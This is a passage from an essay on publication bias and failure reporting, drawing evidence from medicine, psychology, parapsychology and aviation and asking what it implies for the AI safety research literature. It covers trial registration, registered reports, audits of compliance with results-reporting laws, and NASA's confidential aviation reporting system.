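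The closest substitute is *Weak baselines and reporting biases lead to overoptimism in machine learning* (McGreivy and Hakim, 2024), though its topic is fairly narrow. It reviewed attempts to solve the equations of fluid flow faster with neural networks than with standard numerical methods. Of 82 articles that compared the two, 76 claimed that machine learning did better and four that it did worse. But 60 of the 76 made an unfair comparison. Some compared a fast, imprecise neural network with a slow, precise standard method, which could also have run faster at lower precision. Others chose an inefficient standard method. McGreivy and Hakim repeated the comparison for ten articles with a stronger standard method, which outperformed machine learning in seven of them.

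They also looked for missing negative results in a random sample of 60 articles on physics-informed neural networks, a popular technique that experts know to be slower than standard methods at this task. Only five of the 60 abstracts (8%) mentioned relative speed, compared with 61 (80%) of the 76 abstracts that claimed to outperform standard methods.

The contrast is weaker evidence than it looks, because McGreivy and Hakim included an article in the group of 76 only if it compared speeds somewhere, a condition the 60 did not have to meet. Only seven of the 60 compared speeds, and five of those seven did so in the abstract, close to the 80% in the other group. A fairer test would include articles on the other techniques that never mentioned speed. It is still suspicious that 53 of the 60 articles did not mention a known weakness, and McGreivy and Hakim describe their findings as evidence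 of biased reporting, but not proof.

In a separate random sample, 220 of 232 abstracts with experimental results (95%) mentioned only positive ones, and none mentioned only negative ones. For comparison, Lee cites a study of more than 4,600 papers from many disciplines, in which the share of positive results peaked at 88.6% in 2005. All these machine learning figures are based on published articles, so they cannot show how many failed attempts produced no article.

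### Whether weak studies deserve obscurity

Some people would reply that many null results stay unpublished for a good reason. A study with too few participants or a broken measurement will often find no effect, and readers learn little from it.

The TESS cohort is the better test of this reply, because every study in it had passed a quality check before anyone knew the result. Reviewers accepted only about 23% of proposals from 2010 onwards, the programme required enough participants to detect a plausible effect, and nearly all the studies used the same survey company. Null results were still much less likely to become papers after Franco and colleagues allowed for the researchers' discipline and publication record. Two researchers whose TESS experiments had failed to support their hypotheses later published support for them using smaller samples of people who were easy to recruit, so the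 unpublished studies were probably better than the published ones.

Poor quality doesn't explain the unpublished antidepressant trials well either. Well-funded companies had run the antidepressant trials according to international guidelines, and the unpublished trials were about as large as the published ones, with a median of 146 patients compared with 153. Turner and colleagues thought that if a trial was too flawed to publish, the company owed its patients a public explanation. Concern about quality also doesn't easily explain the 11 misleading articles, because trials too weak to support a negative conclusion would also be too weak to support a positive one.

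Some null results may not be worth a paper. A study can pass review as a proposal and still go badly, and some of the 31 unwritten TESS experiments may have had faults that only the researchers who ran them noticed. The reply would also be stronger in a field where nobody checks projects at the start. Even there, weak studies would distort the record only if people treated them differently depending on their results, as seems to have happened with the unfair comparisons in machine learning.

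### Why these rates do not transfer to AI safety

These publication rates differ too much for any one of them to be used to correct the AI safety literature. Unsuccessful trials were published accurately 8% of the time for the older antidepressants, by the original count, and 47% of the time for the newer ones. Null survey experiments were published 21% of the time.

Suppose that 90% of the papers on some safety technique report success. If researchers hid and disguised failures as often as in the older antidepressant trials, the true success rate would be about 31%. At the rates in the trials of newer antidepressants, it would be about 80%. At the TESS rates, leaving out mixed results, it would be about 75%. Nobody has the data to choose between these estimates.

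Publication rates in AI safety could be higher or lower. Researchers can post a failure on a forum in an afternoon without a journal's approval, which removes the obstacle that 15 of the 26 TESS authors described. But AI companies can keep a whole project confidential, and no regulator holds a complete list of their safety experiments.

Deciding what counts as a failure would also be harder in AI safety. The FDA compared each trial with a measure chosen in advance and still judged 12 of the 74 questionable, but many AI safety projects never had such a measure. The cohorts began with formal studies that had reached a regulator, a grant programme or a registry. Such lists leave out projects abandoned early, so a similar study in AI safety could miss a large share of the failures.

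Finally, these cohorts mainly measured whether people published null results. Reports of harm may follow a different pattern. In earlier research, Turner and colleagues found that journal articles on the older antidepressants often reported serious side effects incompletely and in ways that did not match the FDA's files. Someone who discovers that a safeguard has made a model more dangerous has more reason to keep quiet than someone who finds no effect, but also more reason to warn others. The publication rate for null results therefore cannot show whether harmful results are more or less likely to be published.

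## Comparisons of results before and after registration

Cohort studies can show how many failures are missing from the record, but not how to prevent this. Medicine's main remedy has been to require researchers to register trials in advance. If registration works, published results should have become less positive once it was required.

### How registration became compulsory

A 1997 US law created ClinicalTrials.gov, but registration remained largely voluntary for several years and registries held only a small proportion of trials. Medical journals had more influence over researchers, who needed somewhere to publish. In 2004 the International Committee of Medical Journal Editors (ICMJE), whose 11 member journals included *The Lancet* and the *New England Journal of Medicine*, used this influence to require registration. Under the rule in ICMJE's *Clinical Trial Registration*, the member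 journals would consider a trial that began enrolling patients after 1 July 2005 only if its researchers had registered it by the time enrolment began. Researchers had until 13 September 2005 to register trials already under way.

An entry had to give the hypothesis, the funder, the target number of patients and the outcomes. The *primary outcome* is the main measure researchers will use to judge the treatment, and the others are *secondary outcomes*. The editors expected companies to complain that competitors could read their plans, but thought that greater public confidence would make up for this.

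In 2007 a second US law required registration for many trials of drugs and devices. It also required many sponsors to post their results, though not all do so on time.

### Heart trials before and after 2000

The best-known before-and-after comparison is *Likelihood of Null Effects of Large NHLBI Clinical Trials Has Increased* (Kaplan and Irvin, 2015). It covers 55 large trials of drugs and dietary supplements for heart and circulatory disease, all funded by the National Heart, Lung, and Blood Institute (NHLBI), a US government agency.

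| Effect on the primary outcome | Published before 2000 | Published in 2000 or later |
|---|---|---|
| Significant benefit | 17 (57%) | 2 (8%) |
| No significant effect | 12 (40%) | 22 (88%) |
| Significant harm | 1 (3%) | 1 (4%) |
| Total | 30 | 25 |

A drop this large would be very unlikely by chance (p = 0.0005). But all of the later trials were registered before publication and none of the earlier ones were, so other changes around 2000 could explain the drop just as well as registration.

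Kaplan and Irvin could rule out some other explanations for why fewer of the later trials showed benefits. Benefits would have been harder to show if the later trials had compared drugs with effective treatments instead of placebos, but 60% of the earlier trials and 64% of the later ones used a placebo. Company support would tend to make results more positive, and companies had contributed funds or drugs to 23 of the 25 later trials.

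Publication bias could have produced the drop if null trials often went unpublished before 2000 and were usually published afterwards. Kaplan and Irvin cite an earlier finding that 97% of the institute's large trials were published, but that analysis covered only papers from after 2000. In their own search, they found no main paper for 10 of 84 trials. Even if all ten were early trials that found no benefit, the early success rate would still be 17 of 40, or 43%.

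The success rate may also have fallen because the later trials tested less promising treatments. Approvals of new heart drugs had been falling since about 1998. Kaplan and Irvin reply that nearly all the treatments had already been studied and approved. That only partly answers the objection, because a drug approved for one purpose can fail at another. The mix of treatments did change. At least eight of the later trials tested hormones, vitamins or omega-3 fats, and none found a benefit. Excluding these eight raises the later success rate only to 2 of 17, or 12%.

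Improvements in ordinary care are harder to rule out as an explanation, as Kaplan and Irvin acknowledge. Suppose a drug prevents a quarter of heart attacks, and a trial gives it to 2,000 patients and a placebo to another 2,000. If 20% of the placebo group would have a heart attack, the trial has about a 99% chance of detecting the benefit. If better care has already cut that figure to 8%, the chance falls to about 70%, even though the drug still prevents a quarter of heart attacks. Better care probably isn't the whole explanation, because the later trials' estimates also clustered more closely around no effect.

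Other rules and practices changed too. Journals adopted stricter reporting standards, and the share of trials that published a diagram accounting for their participants rose from 17% to 56%. The institute was directly involved in nearly 80% of the later trials, whereas outside researchers had initiated most of the earlier ones. Kaplan and Irvin could not separate the effects of these changes from the effect of registration, and say their study does not establish a cause.

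Their best evidence for registration comes from the other outcomes of the later trials. Twelve of the 25 found a significant benefit on some cardiovascular measure other than the primary one. If the researchers had been free to choose their main result afterwards, about half the later trials could have reported a success, close to the earlier rate. Even a trial of a useless drug with 20 independent outcome measures has about a 40% chance of at least one significant result in the drug's favour. However, this shows only that researchers before 2000 could have chosen their main result afterwards, not that they did.

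A further reason for doubt is that 18 of the 25 later trials received their first funding before 2000, the year the registry opened, and only one of those 18 showed a benefit. Registration may have stopped the researchers from changing their primary outcome at the end, but it can hardly have influenced which treatments they chose to test.

The 8% figure is also low compared with the success rate in very large trials. *Agreement Between Mega-Trials and Smaller Trials* (2024) found that 33 of 120 such trials (28%) significantly favoured the treatment on the primary outcome. It would therefore be a mistake to treat 8% as the success rate of medical treatments when researchers report results honestly.

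### Registered reports in psychology

Unlike registration alone, a registered report commits a journal to publishing a study even if the results are disappointing. It does this by splitting peer review into two stages. Researchers first submit their question, hypotheses, methods and planned analysis, before collecting any data. Reviewers can then ask for changes while the study can still be improved. If the editor is satisfied, the journal promises to publish the paper whatever the results. According to *Practical routes to preregistration* (2025), any later changes to the plan must be minor and need the editor's approval.

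The researchers then run the study and submit the full paper. Reviewers check that the researchers followed the plan and that the evidence supports the conclusions, but they cannot reject the paper for having dull results or a method they now dislike. The researchers may add analyses they thought of afterwards if they label them as such. More than 300 journals offer the format, which the journal *Cortex* launched in 2013.

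Scheel, Schijen and Lakens (2021) compared published registered reports with a random sample of 152 standard psychology papers. In 96% of the standard papers and 44% of the registered reports, the results supported the first hypothesis tested.

One objection is that researchers may save this format for their riskier ideas, since they will get a publication even if the idea fails. A simple model shows how much this could explain. If a share *t* of the hypotheses are true, and studies detect a true effect with probability *w* and wrongly find an effect with probability *f*, the share of hypotheses supported is *tw* + (1 − *t*)*f*. If *w* is 90% and *f* is 5%, a support rate of 44% means that about 46% of the hypotheses were true. If standard papers tested safer hypotheses and 70% of those were true, about 65% of them would be supported.

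Riskier hypotheses could therefore explain a sizeable gap, but not why 96% of the standard papers reported support. Even if every hypothesis in those papers were true, studies this sensitive would support only 90% of them, and many psychology studies are less sensitive. Researchers had either left failures unpublished or adjusted hypotheses and analyses until something worked. Part of the excess may also come from the scoring, since Scheel and colleagues counted partial support as support.

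The standard papers in that comparison could also differ from the registered reports in topic and journal. *Comparative Analysis of Registered Reports and the Standard Research Literature* (O'Mahony, 2023) therefore matched each of 170 registered reports to two standard papers from the same journal and period, with topics and designs as similar as possible. On average, the results at least partly supported 46% of the hypotheses in a registered report and 78% of those in a standard paper. This gap of 32 percentage points is smaller than the 52-point gap in the earlier study, partly because O'Mahony counted every hypothesis instead of only the first. The matched papers may still differ in how risky their hypotheses were and how careful the researchers were.

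### Filing a plan without review

Most preregistration involves much less scrutiny than a registered report. Researchers put a plan on a public website, nobody reviews it, and no journal promises to publish the results. In *Preregistration in practice*, van den Akker, van Assen and colleagues (2023) compared 193 preregistered psychology studies, excluding registered reports, with 193 similar studies that were not preregistered. They expected fewer positive results in the preregistered group, but the proportions were almost identical (69% and 68%).

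The preregistered studies also had larger samples, with a median of 216 people compared with 116 in the other studies, and more of them had calculated in advance how many participants they needed. Larger samples detect more true effects, which could have hidden a fall in false positives, but adjusting for sample size did not change the result.

This result does not rule out a moderate effect, because the confidence interval for preregistered studies runs from about 55% to 79%. Van den Akker and colleagues also had to count results differently in the two groups. For preregistered studies, they counted results that matched a hypothesis in the plan. The other studies had no plan, so they counted nearly every result that was not a check or labelled as exploratory. That probably included minor results that the researchers had never predicted, which would make the unregistered studies look less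 successful than they were on their main hypotheses. The comparison also covered only published studies, so it missed preregistered failures that never became papers.

Two other comparisons grouped registered reports with ordinary preregistrations and found gaps of intermediate size. Schäfer and Schwarz found positive results in 64% of preregistered papers and 79% of others. Toth and colleagues found them in 48% and 66%, respectively.

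*The Uptake of Preregistration* (Bennett, Blake and colleagues, 2026) examined 2,006 sports science articles published in 2024, of which only 10% were preregistered. Among the papers that stated a hypothesis, the results fully supported it in 45% of the preregistered ones and 57% of the others. Bennett and colleagues call this effect negligible, based on a standard measure of association. That seems too dismissive, because when they planned the study they treated a difference of about ten points as practically meaningful, and the difference they found was slightly larger.

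More worryingly, they found that of the 134 preregistered papers with a hypothesis, 93 (69%) either had a plan with no hypothesis or reported a different hypothesis from the one in the plan. Preregistration could hardly have stopped these researchers from choosing a hypothesis to fit their results.

A stricter registry seems to have had a larger effect in parapsychology, which looks for evidence of psychic abilities. The Koestler Parapsychology Unit in Edinburgh has run the registry since 2012. Its administrators review the plan of every study meant to test a hypothesis, and have asked for revisions to almost all of them. Once testing starts, researchers cannot change or withdraw the plan. *Study preregistration* (Wiseman and Watt, 2026) found that results supported 16 of 100 hypotheses in the registered studies, compared with 95 of 204 in unregistered studies from the same journals.

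Parapsychology is a useful case because psychic abilities probably don't exist. If they don't, honest tests should give positive results only about 5% of the time. The 47% among unregistered studies then shows how many positive results researchers can produce when there is no effect. The 16% among registered studies is also above 5%, so registration did not remove every source of error. Wiseman and Watt mention poor randomisation and participants picking up information by ordinary means as possible flaws. Watt helped to found the registry, so an independent repetition would be worthwhile.

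| Comparison | What registration involved | Positive results, registered | Positive results, unregistered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scheel and colleagues | Review and promise to publish | 44% | 96% |
| O’Mahony | Review and promise to publish | 46% | 78% |
| Wiseman and Watt | Review of the plan | 16% | 47% |
| Toth and colleagues | Mixture | 48% | 66% |
| Schäfer and Schwarz | Mixture | 64% | 79% |
| Bennett and colleagues | Mostly a filed plan | 45% | 57% |
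| Van den Akker and colleagues | Filed plan only | 69% | 68% |

The gaps are generally larger where someone reviewed the plan, which suggests that reviewing a plan matters more than filing it. But the studies counted results in different ways, so the exact order of the gaps means little. Evidence from clinical trials is also mixed. Wiseman and Watt cite one comparison that found no difference in outcomes between registered and unregistered trials, and two that found larger reported effects in unregistered trials.

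### Checking the plan against the paper

Turner and colleagues could identify the 11 misleading antidepressant articles because they had the companies' original plans to compare with what the journals printed. A public registry lets anyone make the same comparison for trials of any treatment, but someone still has to make it.

*COMPare* (Goldacre, Drysdale and colleagues, 2019) compared the planned and reported outcomes of every trial that five leading medical journals published over six weeks in late 2015. The team took the planned outcomes from a protocol dated before the trial began, or from the registry entry if no such protocol was public. All five journals were listed as endorsing CONSORT, a set of reporting standards that allows researchers to change their outcomes if the paper declares and explains the change. The team therefore counted only undeclared changes as misreporting.

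The 67 trials had planned 97 primary outcomes, 19 of which did not appear in the papers. Of 818 planned secondary outcomes, 367 were missing. The papers also contained 365 new outcomes that their authors had not declared as new, an average of 5.4 per trial. Of the 67 trials, 58 had discrepancies that needed correction, and Goldacre and colleagues wrote to the journal about each one.

| Journal | Trials checked | Letters sent | Letters published |
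|---|---|---|---|
| *Annals of Internal Medicine* | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| *British Medical Journal* | 3 | 2 | 2 |
| *Journal of the American Medical Association* (*JAMA*) | 13 | 11 | 0 |
| *The Lancet* | 24 | 20 | 16 |
| *New England Journal of Medicine* | 22 | 20 | 0 |
| Total | 67 | 58 | 23 |

*The Lancet* gave readers two weeks to submit a letter, then took an average of 150 days to publish the ones it accepted. Only one of the 58 trials received a formal correction to its outcomes.

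Some editors disagreed with the approach itself. Those at *Annals* wrote that pre-specification matters but "is not an altar at which to worship", since a planned outcome can turn out to be a poor one. That is true, but CONSORT already allows authors to change outcomes if they disclose the change. *JAMA* and the *New England Journal* said they lacked space for every planned outcome, although their papers included many unplanned ones. *JAMA* also regarded errors in registry entries as mainly a problem for the people who run registries.

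The *New England Journal* suggested that any interested reader could compare the plan with the paper. Goldacre's team found that this took between one and seven hours per trial, so few readers are likely to do it. The comparison can also be difficult. The journal sent reporters a list of six errors it said the team had made in assessing one trial, but according to Goldacre and colleagues, all six criticisms were wrong. In one case, the editors had confused the fourth week of treatment with the fourth week after treatment ended.

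This account of the dispute comes from one of the parties to it. But the team published its assessment of every outcome, and in response to critics who had a strong motive to find mistakes, it acknowledged only two errors among 756 discrepancies. The editors' stronger argument was that registry entries were often vague or out of date. For one trial, the team found three different sets of planned outcomes in two registries and a protocol from the same period.

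Goldacre and colleagues did not assess whether the changes made treatments look better, and many of the missing secondary outcomes may have been unimportant. An earlier review they cite found that outcome switching favoured significant results in about half the trials where researchers had checked. The COMPare figures therefore show that authors often departed from their plans, but not how much this misled doctors.

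These trials appeared ten years after the editors' rule took effect, and editors from four of the five journals had signed the 2004 statement. The registry made it possible to find the discrepancies, but the journals had not caught them before publication. A journal could check more easily than outsiders, because it could ask the authors to explain any apparent discrepancy before accepting the paper.

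### What before-and-after designs can establish

A before-and-after comparison can show that reported success fell, and a large enough fall can rule out chance. But the comparison alone can't show that registration caused the fall, because reforms tend to happen around the same time and the research itself keeps changing. Comparing registered and unregistered studies from the same period avoids that problem, but researchers who choose to register may be more careful or test different ideas.

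A lower success rate also does not prove that the record has become more accurate, because researchers might have stopped exaggerating, journals might have published more failures, or the treatments might have become worse. The heart trials therefore do not show that the earlier benefits were false. Repeating the earlier trials would be a better test. Comparing each plan with its paper, as Goldacre's team did, gives more direct evidence of misreporting because it requires no assumptions about other studies, but it can't show how researchers would have behaved without filing a plan.

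Separating the effect of registration from that of other changes would require some researchers to start registering before others, ideally in an order chosen by lot. This is particularly important in AI safety, where models and methods change so quickly that projects from successive years may have little in common. A funder could draw lots to decide which grantees must file a reviewed plan this year and which can wait until the next. If about 70% of projects without a plan reported success, the funder would need roughly 93 projects in each group for an 80% chance of detecting a fall to 50% among those with one. The Long-Term Future Fund paid out more grants than that in the 16 months to April 2023, though not all of them were for research that could have been registered.

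## Audits of whether researchers comply with registration rules

A registry entry shows that a trial took place, but it can reveal a failure only if someone later adds the results. The United States, the European Union and the United Kingdom now require this by law for many trials. Because the registries are public, anyone can count how many trials past their reporting deadline have no results.

### What the laws require

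The 2007 US law covers most trials of drugs, biological products and medical devices that the FDA regulates. It excludes observational studies, behavioural studies and *phase 1* trials, which are usually the first small safety tests in people. *The importance of ClinicalTrials.gov in informing trial design, conduct, and results* explains that most of the half a million studies on the registry are therefore not legally required to post results. The duty usually falls on the *sponsor*, the organisation that starts a trial and takes responsibility for it. Detailed regulations took effect in January 2017.

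In the EU, guidelines required sponsors to post results within 12 months of a trial's end, or six months for some trials in children. From December 2016 the requirement covered completed trials going back to 2004, but the guidelines had no formal means of enforcement. A stronger law took effect in 2022, along with a new registry, the Clinical Trials Information System (CTIS).

After the UK left the European system in January 2021, posting trial results was official policy there but did not become a legal duty until 28 April 2026. Under the new rules, set out in the UK Health Research Authority (HRA)'s *Research transparency requirements for clinical trials*, sponsors must also register a drug trial before recruiting the first participant or within 90 days of its approval, whichever is sooner. Trials already under way had until 27 July 2026 to register, according to the HRA's *Clinical trials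 regulations*.

| | United States | European Union | United Kingdom |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trials covered | Most drug and device trials after phase 1 | Drug trials | Drug trials |
| What sponsors must post | Summary results | A scientific summary and one for lay readers | A summary, plus an offer to send participants one they can understand |
| Deadline | 12 months after the last data on the primary outcome | 12 months after the trial ends | 12 months after the trial ends, unless the sponsor has a deferral or waiver |
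| Possible penalty | Fines, injunctions, loss of grants, prosecution | Sanctions by national regulators, including fines | Infringement notices, prosecution |

The American deadline can arrive much earlier than the others. If a trial measures its primary outcome after one year but follows patients for five, its results are due four years earlier under the American rule than under the European one.

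In the US, the fine for failing to publish trial results is up to $10,000 a day, according to *FDA nudges sponsors, researchers to publish trial results* by RAPS, a society for regulatory professionals. In the UK, failing to register a trial or publish its results is an offence for the first time, according to *Countdown to Compliance* (2026) by Citeline, a company that sells trial-reporting services. The first results under the British rules are not due until spring 2027, so nobody can audit them yet.

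### How many trials reported

*Assessing compliance to reporting mandates in glioblastoma-related clinical trials* summarises an early audit of compliance with the American law by Anderson and colleagues (2015). Goldacre, DeVito and colleagues audited the old European register in *Compliance with requirement to report results on the EU Clinical Trials Register* (2018). In 2020, DeVito, Bacon and Goldacre audited trials on the American registry that fell under the 2017 regulations.

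Three newer sets of figures appeared in 2026. The US FDA (2026) published the result of an internal analysis. Till Bruckner, founder of the campaign group TranspariMED, led a study of the first 234 trials to become due on CTIS, which he summarised in May in *Half of clinical trials of medicines in Europe violate new transparency law*. The HRA's *New research transparency data on UK clinical trials published* (2026) gives figures for UK trials that ended in 2023.

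| Audit | Trials due | Reported on time | Reported at all |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States, 2015 | 13,327 | 13.4% | – |
| European Union, 2018 | 7,274 | – | 49.5% |
| United States, 2020 | 4,209 | 40.9% | 63.8% |
| United States, 2026 | Not stated | – | 70.4% |
| European Union, 2026 | 234 | 49.6% | 58.1% |
| United Kingdom, 2026 | Not stated | 32% | – |

Trial reporting in the United States seems to have improved, but the audits covered different kinds of trials. The FDA's analysis covered trials "highly likely" to fall under the law and did not include a figure for how many reported on time.

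The new European figure is preliminary because most of the more than 8,400 relevant trials in CTIS are still running or ended recently. It probably also overstates compliance. Citeline's *CTIS results in the spotlight* points out that Bruckner's team checked only two of the 24 items the law requires in a results summary.

The British figure is based on what sponsors told the HRA. Another 44% said they had not published, and 24% never sent in their final report. If all 24% had published, the true rate would be 56%.

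None of these audits measures publication bias directly, because they count missing results without showing whether the missing trials failed. The FDA says companies often withhold negative results. The antidepressant studies are consistent with this, but the FDA's own count cannot confirm it. Some results are delayed for reasons other than failure. Kaplan (2026), in *Changes in evidence used for FDA Novel Drug Approvals*, catalogued 6,763 studies linked to drugs that were approved between 2016 and 2024. Results took more than a year to appear on average, even though these drugs had succeeded.

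### Why universities did worse than companies

In the 2018 European audit, companies reported their results more often than non-commercial sponsors did, even though a company can lose sales by publishing a failed trial. Companies had reported 68% of their due trials, while universities, hospitals and other non-commercial sponsors had reported 11%. Among sponsors with at least 50 registered trials, 11 had reported everything and 32 had reported nothing. According to Reuters, the 11 were all companies and the 32 were all hospitals, universities or research institutes (Kelland 2018, *Half of Europe's clinical trials fail to report results despite EU rule*).

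Companies continued to report results more often than non-commercial sponsors. Dal-Ré, Goldacre and colleagues (2021), in *European non-commercial sponsors showed substantial variation in results reporting*, found that the ten largest companies had reported results for 2,989 of 3,024 due trials (98.8%), while leading non-commercial sponsors had done so for 1,058 of 1,916 (55%). Among French trials completed in 2021, 69% in the private sector and 21% in the public sector had results in a registry within three years, according to Prescrire's *Will clinical trial registries finally contain all results?* (2026).

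The most likely explanation is that a large company runs many trials and can give the job of posting results to a permanent office. At a university, the job often falls to the doctor who led the trial, who may do it once in a career and may have moved elsewhere by the deadline. In *Evaluating the current landscape of clinical trials registration and results reporting policies*, Keyes, Reynolds and colleagues (2025) note that American academic centres historically had few staff and policies for this work, though their survey found that it was getting more attention than six years earlier. Companies also depend on regulators to approve their products, which gives them an added reason to comply.

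High compliance does not make companies more honest in general. The companies in the antidepressant studies had filed every trial with the FDA, where a regulator was checking, but still left many out of the journals.

### Threats and fines

Before the FDA can fine a sponsor, it must send a *pre-notice* asking the sponsor to fix a possible violation. If the sponsor does not, the agency can issue a formal notice of noncompliance, and after another 30 days it can impose a fine. As of April 2026, it had sent 232 pre-notices since 2013 and eight formal notices since 2021, according to FDA Law Blog's *Results May Vary, But Reporting Shouldn’t*.

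As of July 2026, FDA's *Notices of Noncompliance and Civil Money Penalty Actions* listed five companies, a foundation and two individual doctors, but no fines. Campaigners had petitioned the agency to publish its pre-notices and start imposing fines. According to Citeline's *Clinical Trial Reporting*, the agency agreed to publish the pre-notices but refused the rest, citing its discretion over enforcement.

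The FDA has since become more active. On 30 March 2026 it sent messages to more than 2,200 companies and researchers about more than 3,000 trials that seemed to lack required results or had not passed a quality check. In October it sent noncompliance letters to two more companies, Duchesnay and Addex Pharma (Russo, 2026, *FDA issues noncompliance letters to 2 biotechs over lack of trial data*).

Even if each of the 232 pre-notices had been about a different one of those 3,000 trials, more than 92% of the trials would have had no pre-notice. A fine of $10,000 a day comes to $3.65 million over a year, but if the FDA imposed it for only one of the 3,000 trials, the average fine would be about $1,200 per trial. A busy hospital could easily decide that other work was more urgent.

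European regulators have been no stricter. Citeline reports that none has yet punished a sponsor for failing to post results on the EU's Clinical Trials Information System (CTIS). The European Medicines Agency (EMA)'s *Joint response from European Medicines Regulatory Network* (2026) describes checking results as a duty the agency shares with member states and the European Commission. National regulators supervise the trials, while EMA runs CTIS.

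The share of trials with results varies widely between countries, even among trials overseen by a single regulator. *Trends and variation in data quality and availability* found that 53.8% of single-country trials under the British regulator had results on the old register, compared with 7.5% under the Dutch regulator and 4.7% under the Norwegian one.

### What worked without fines

Dal-Ré and colleagues followed 49 large non-commercial sponsors in Europe and found that they improved a great deal between 2018 and 2021. The table shows the totals and the figures for six of the countries.

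| Sponsors | Reported, January 2018 | Reported, May 2021 |
|---|---|---|
| UK (14) | 105 of 250 (42%) | 768 of 814 (94%) |
| Belgium (3) | 1 of 30 (3%) | 90 of 130 (69%) |
| Germany (5) | 1 of 151 (1%) | 133 of 230 (58%) |
| Denmark (3) | 17 of 201 (8%) | 142 of 359 (40%) |
| Netherlands (6) | 0 of 21 (0%) | 20 of 95 (21%) |
| France (3) | 0 of 14 (0%) | 1 of 57 (2%) |
| All 49 sponsors | 147 of 983 (15%) | 1,332 of 2,134 (62%) |

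During this period Goldacre's team launched the EU Trials Tracker, a website that names each sponsor and shows which of its trials are overdue. A British parliamentary committee took up the issue in 2018, and campaigners published reports on individual universities. Dal-Ré and colleagues think these pressures probably helped, but they had no comparison group. Two of them, Goldacre and DeVito, had worked on the tracker.

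The tracker cannot explain the whole pattern, because it named French hospitals as well as British ones. Pressure within each country may explain some of the difference. In Germany, for example, reporting rose after campaigners publicised universities' 7% compliance rate in late 2019. But British institutions may also have had more staff to report results, or found it easier to catch up. The people running a tracker could test its effect by naming a random half of sponsors first and the rest a year later.

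The Bennett Institute runs a similar website for the United States, *Who's sharing their clinical trial results?*, which ranks sponsors and adds up the fines the government could have imposed. Nearly 30% of the trials in the FDA's analysis still had no reported results, so publicly naming sponsors is not always enough to make them report.

The evidence for contacting sponsors individually is more direct. After the Belgian regulator wrote to sponsors about 577 trials with missing results, the sponsors posted results for 45% of the trials, according to RAPS's *Euro Roundup*. Danish sponsors posted about 230 of 300 missing results after their regulator increased its contact with them. Some of these results would have appeared anyway, so the figures are upper limits on what the contact achieved. The HRA raised the share of sponsors that sent in final reports from 68% to 76% by chasing them. Dal-Ré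 and colleagues also cite evidence that personalised emails improved reporting on ClinicalTrials.gov.

The effect of funders' conditions is less certain. *FDA sends notices to more than 2200 sponsors*, from the law firm Greenberg Traurig, lists the loss of government grants among the possible American sanctions. That threat should matter to universities, which depend on grants, but nobody seems to have measured its effect well. Political pressure in France has so far produced mainly promises. After a government report criticised public-sector research, the Paris hospital group AP-HP promised that by 2028 it would post all results from the trials it funded. In 2021 it had reported results for one of the 31 trials that were due to report.

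### The minimum a reporting rule needs

A reporting rule needs a list of who must report, a due date for each report, someone who checks, and a consequence for not complying. A weakness in any of these can make the others ineffective.

The European register let sponsors enter incomplete or contradictory details, which weakened the list of trials and the dates that auditors relied on. *Half of EU clinical trials not complying with guidelines, study finds*, in The Pharmaceutical Journal, reports that in 2018 just under 30% of trials marked as completed had no completion date, so auditors could not tell whether their results were late. In 2021 the leading non-commercial sponsors had 940 trials with missing or contradictory details, and only 228 of those had results. Counting all 940 as due would lower the reporting rate from 55% to 45%, but some were probably still running, so the true rate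 may lie in between. A safer rule would set a provisional deadline at registration and require the sponsor to justify any extension.

Compliance checks have to include reading what sponsors submit. Bruckner's team found 47 supposed results documents on CTIS that omitted the number of participants, some of the primary outcomes, or both. An automated check for uploaded files would have counted them as reports. American reviewers examine submissions and often send them back several times. TranspariMED's *European Medicines Agency takes rapid action on missing clinical trial results* puts the cost of these reviews at up to $14.5 million a year. The European agency has introduced email reminders and a way for national regulators to see overdue trials, but it has not yet promised similar quality checks or a public list of late sponsors.

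The consequence need not be a fine, since British sponsors reached a 94% reporting rate under the European guidelines without any formal penalty. But they seem to have made this effort only on the register that people were watching. In October 2020, thirty leading British universities had 1,468 completed trials without results on the American registry, about 90% of the total, according to *Clinical trial reporting performance of thirty UK universities on ClinicalTrials.gov*. Results were known to be legally due for only four of them. The two groups of sponsors are not identical, and some of the missing results may have appeared in journals or on other registries. Even so, the contrast suggests that institutions able to report nearly everything may not do so unless someone with influence over them, such as a regulator, funder or parliament, asks them to.

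## Anonymous and confidential failure reporting in medicine

To learn about failures that registration rules don't cover, hospitals have copied a system that American aviation set up in 1976, in which people describe what went wrong to someone who has no power to punish them. A nurse might report seeing a colleague give the wrong drug, for example, and a pilot might report that two charts disagree.

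### How the aviation system works

In October 1974 a United Airlines crew had a dangerous incident and reported it to their employer. According to a NASA presentation (2021), there was no way to share the warning with other airlines. That December a TWA flight crashed in an accident that the United incident had foreshadowed.

The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which regulates American aviation, started a reporting programme the following May. But pilots had little reason to trust the body that enforced the rules against them. The pilots' association AOPA says in *NASA seeks input on aviation safety program* that the FAA recognised this and asked NASA to receive the reports instead. NASA has run the Aviation Safety Reporting System (ASRS) since April 1976. The FAA pays for it and offers limited protection to people who submit reports.

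NASA's *ASRS Program Briefing* describes how a report leads to a fix. One warning from 2023 concerned a holding pattern, the loop aircraft fly while they wait, near a navigation beacon called Gipper. The pilots' chart and the controllers' chart showed different directions for the loop.

Someone who notices a problem like this files a report online or by post, and NASA's staff stamp it with the date. Two analysts read it within five working days. They are experienced pilots, controllers and mechanics, so they have a good chance of recognising a hazard the reporter mentions only in passing. If they find one, they remove identifying details and send an alert message to an organisation that can act on it. NASA cannot order a correction. It sent the chart warning as a notice for information, which is less urgent than a full alert bulletin. An FAA office confirmed that the charts disagreed and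 expected to have them corrected by 5 October.

Analysts also group reports about the same event and choose some for fuller study, when they may phone the reporter with questions. They then return the top strip of the report, which carries the reporter's name, as proof of filing. Before a record enters the public database, they remove the airline and any identifying details of the flight, as another NASA (2021) presentation explains. Finally, NASA destroys the original.

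The returned strip matters because someone who broke a rule unintentionally and reported it to NASA within ten days can avoid a fine or a suspended licence, although the FAA may still find that they broke the rule. The protection does not cover crimes, accidents, evidence that a person is unqualified, or anyone whom the FAA has found in violation during the previous five years. Under the FAA's *Advisory Circular 00-46D*, an older version of the rules, NASA's staff pass reports of crimes and accidents to the authorities with the names still attached.

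This exception probably does little harm in aviation, since crashes are hard to hide and are investigated separately. It would do more harm in medicine, because a fatal mistake in a hospital can look like an ordinary death.

People filed about 400 reports a month in the early days and 8,841 a month by 2023. Some of the growth may come from people who file mainly to secure the protection. By the end of 2023, NASA had received 2,068,784 reports and sent 7,436 alerts, or one for every 278 reports. In the last ten of those years, it sent about one for every 600. NASA uses the other reports for research and for a monthly newsletter, *Callback*, which prints extracts as lessons for other crews.

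### Anonymous or confidential

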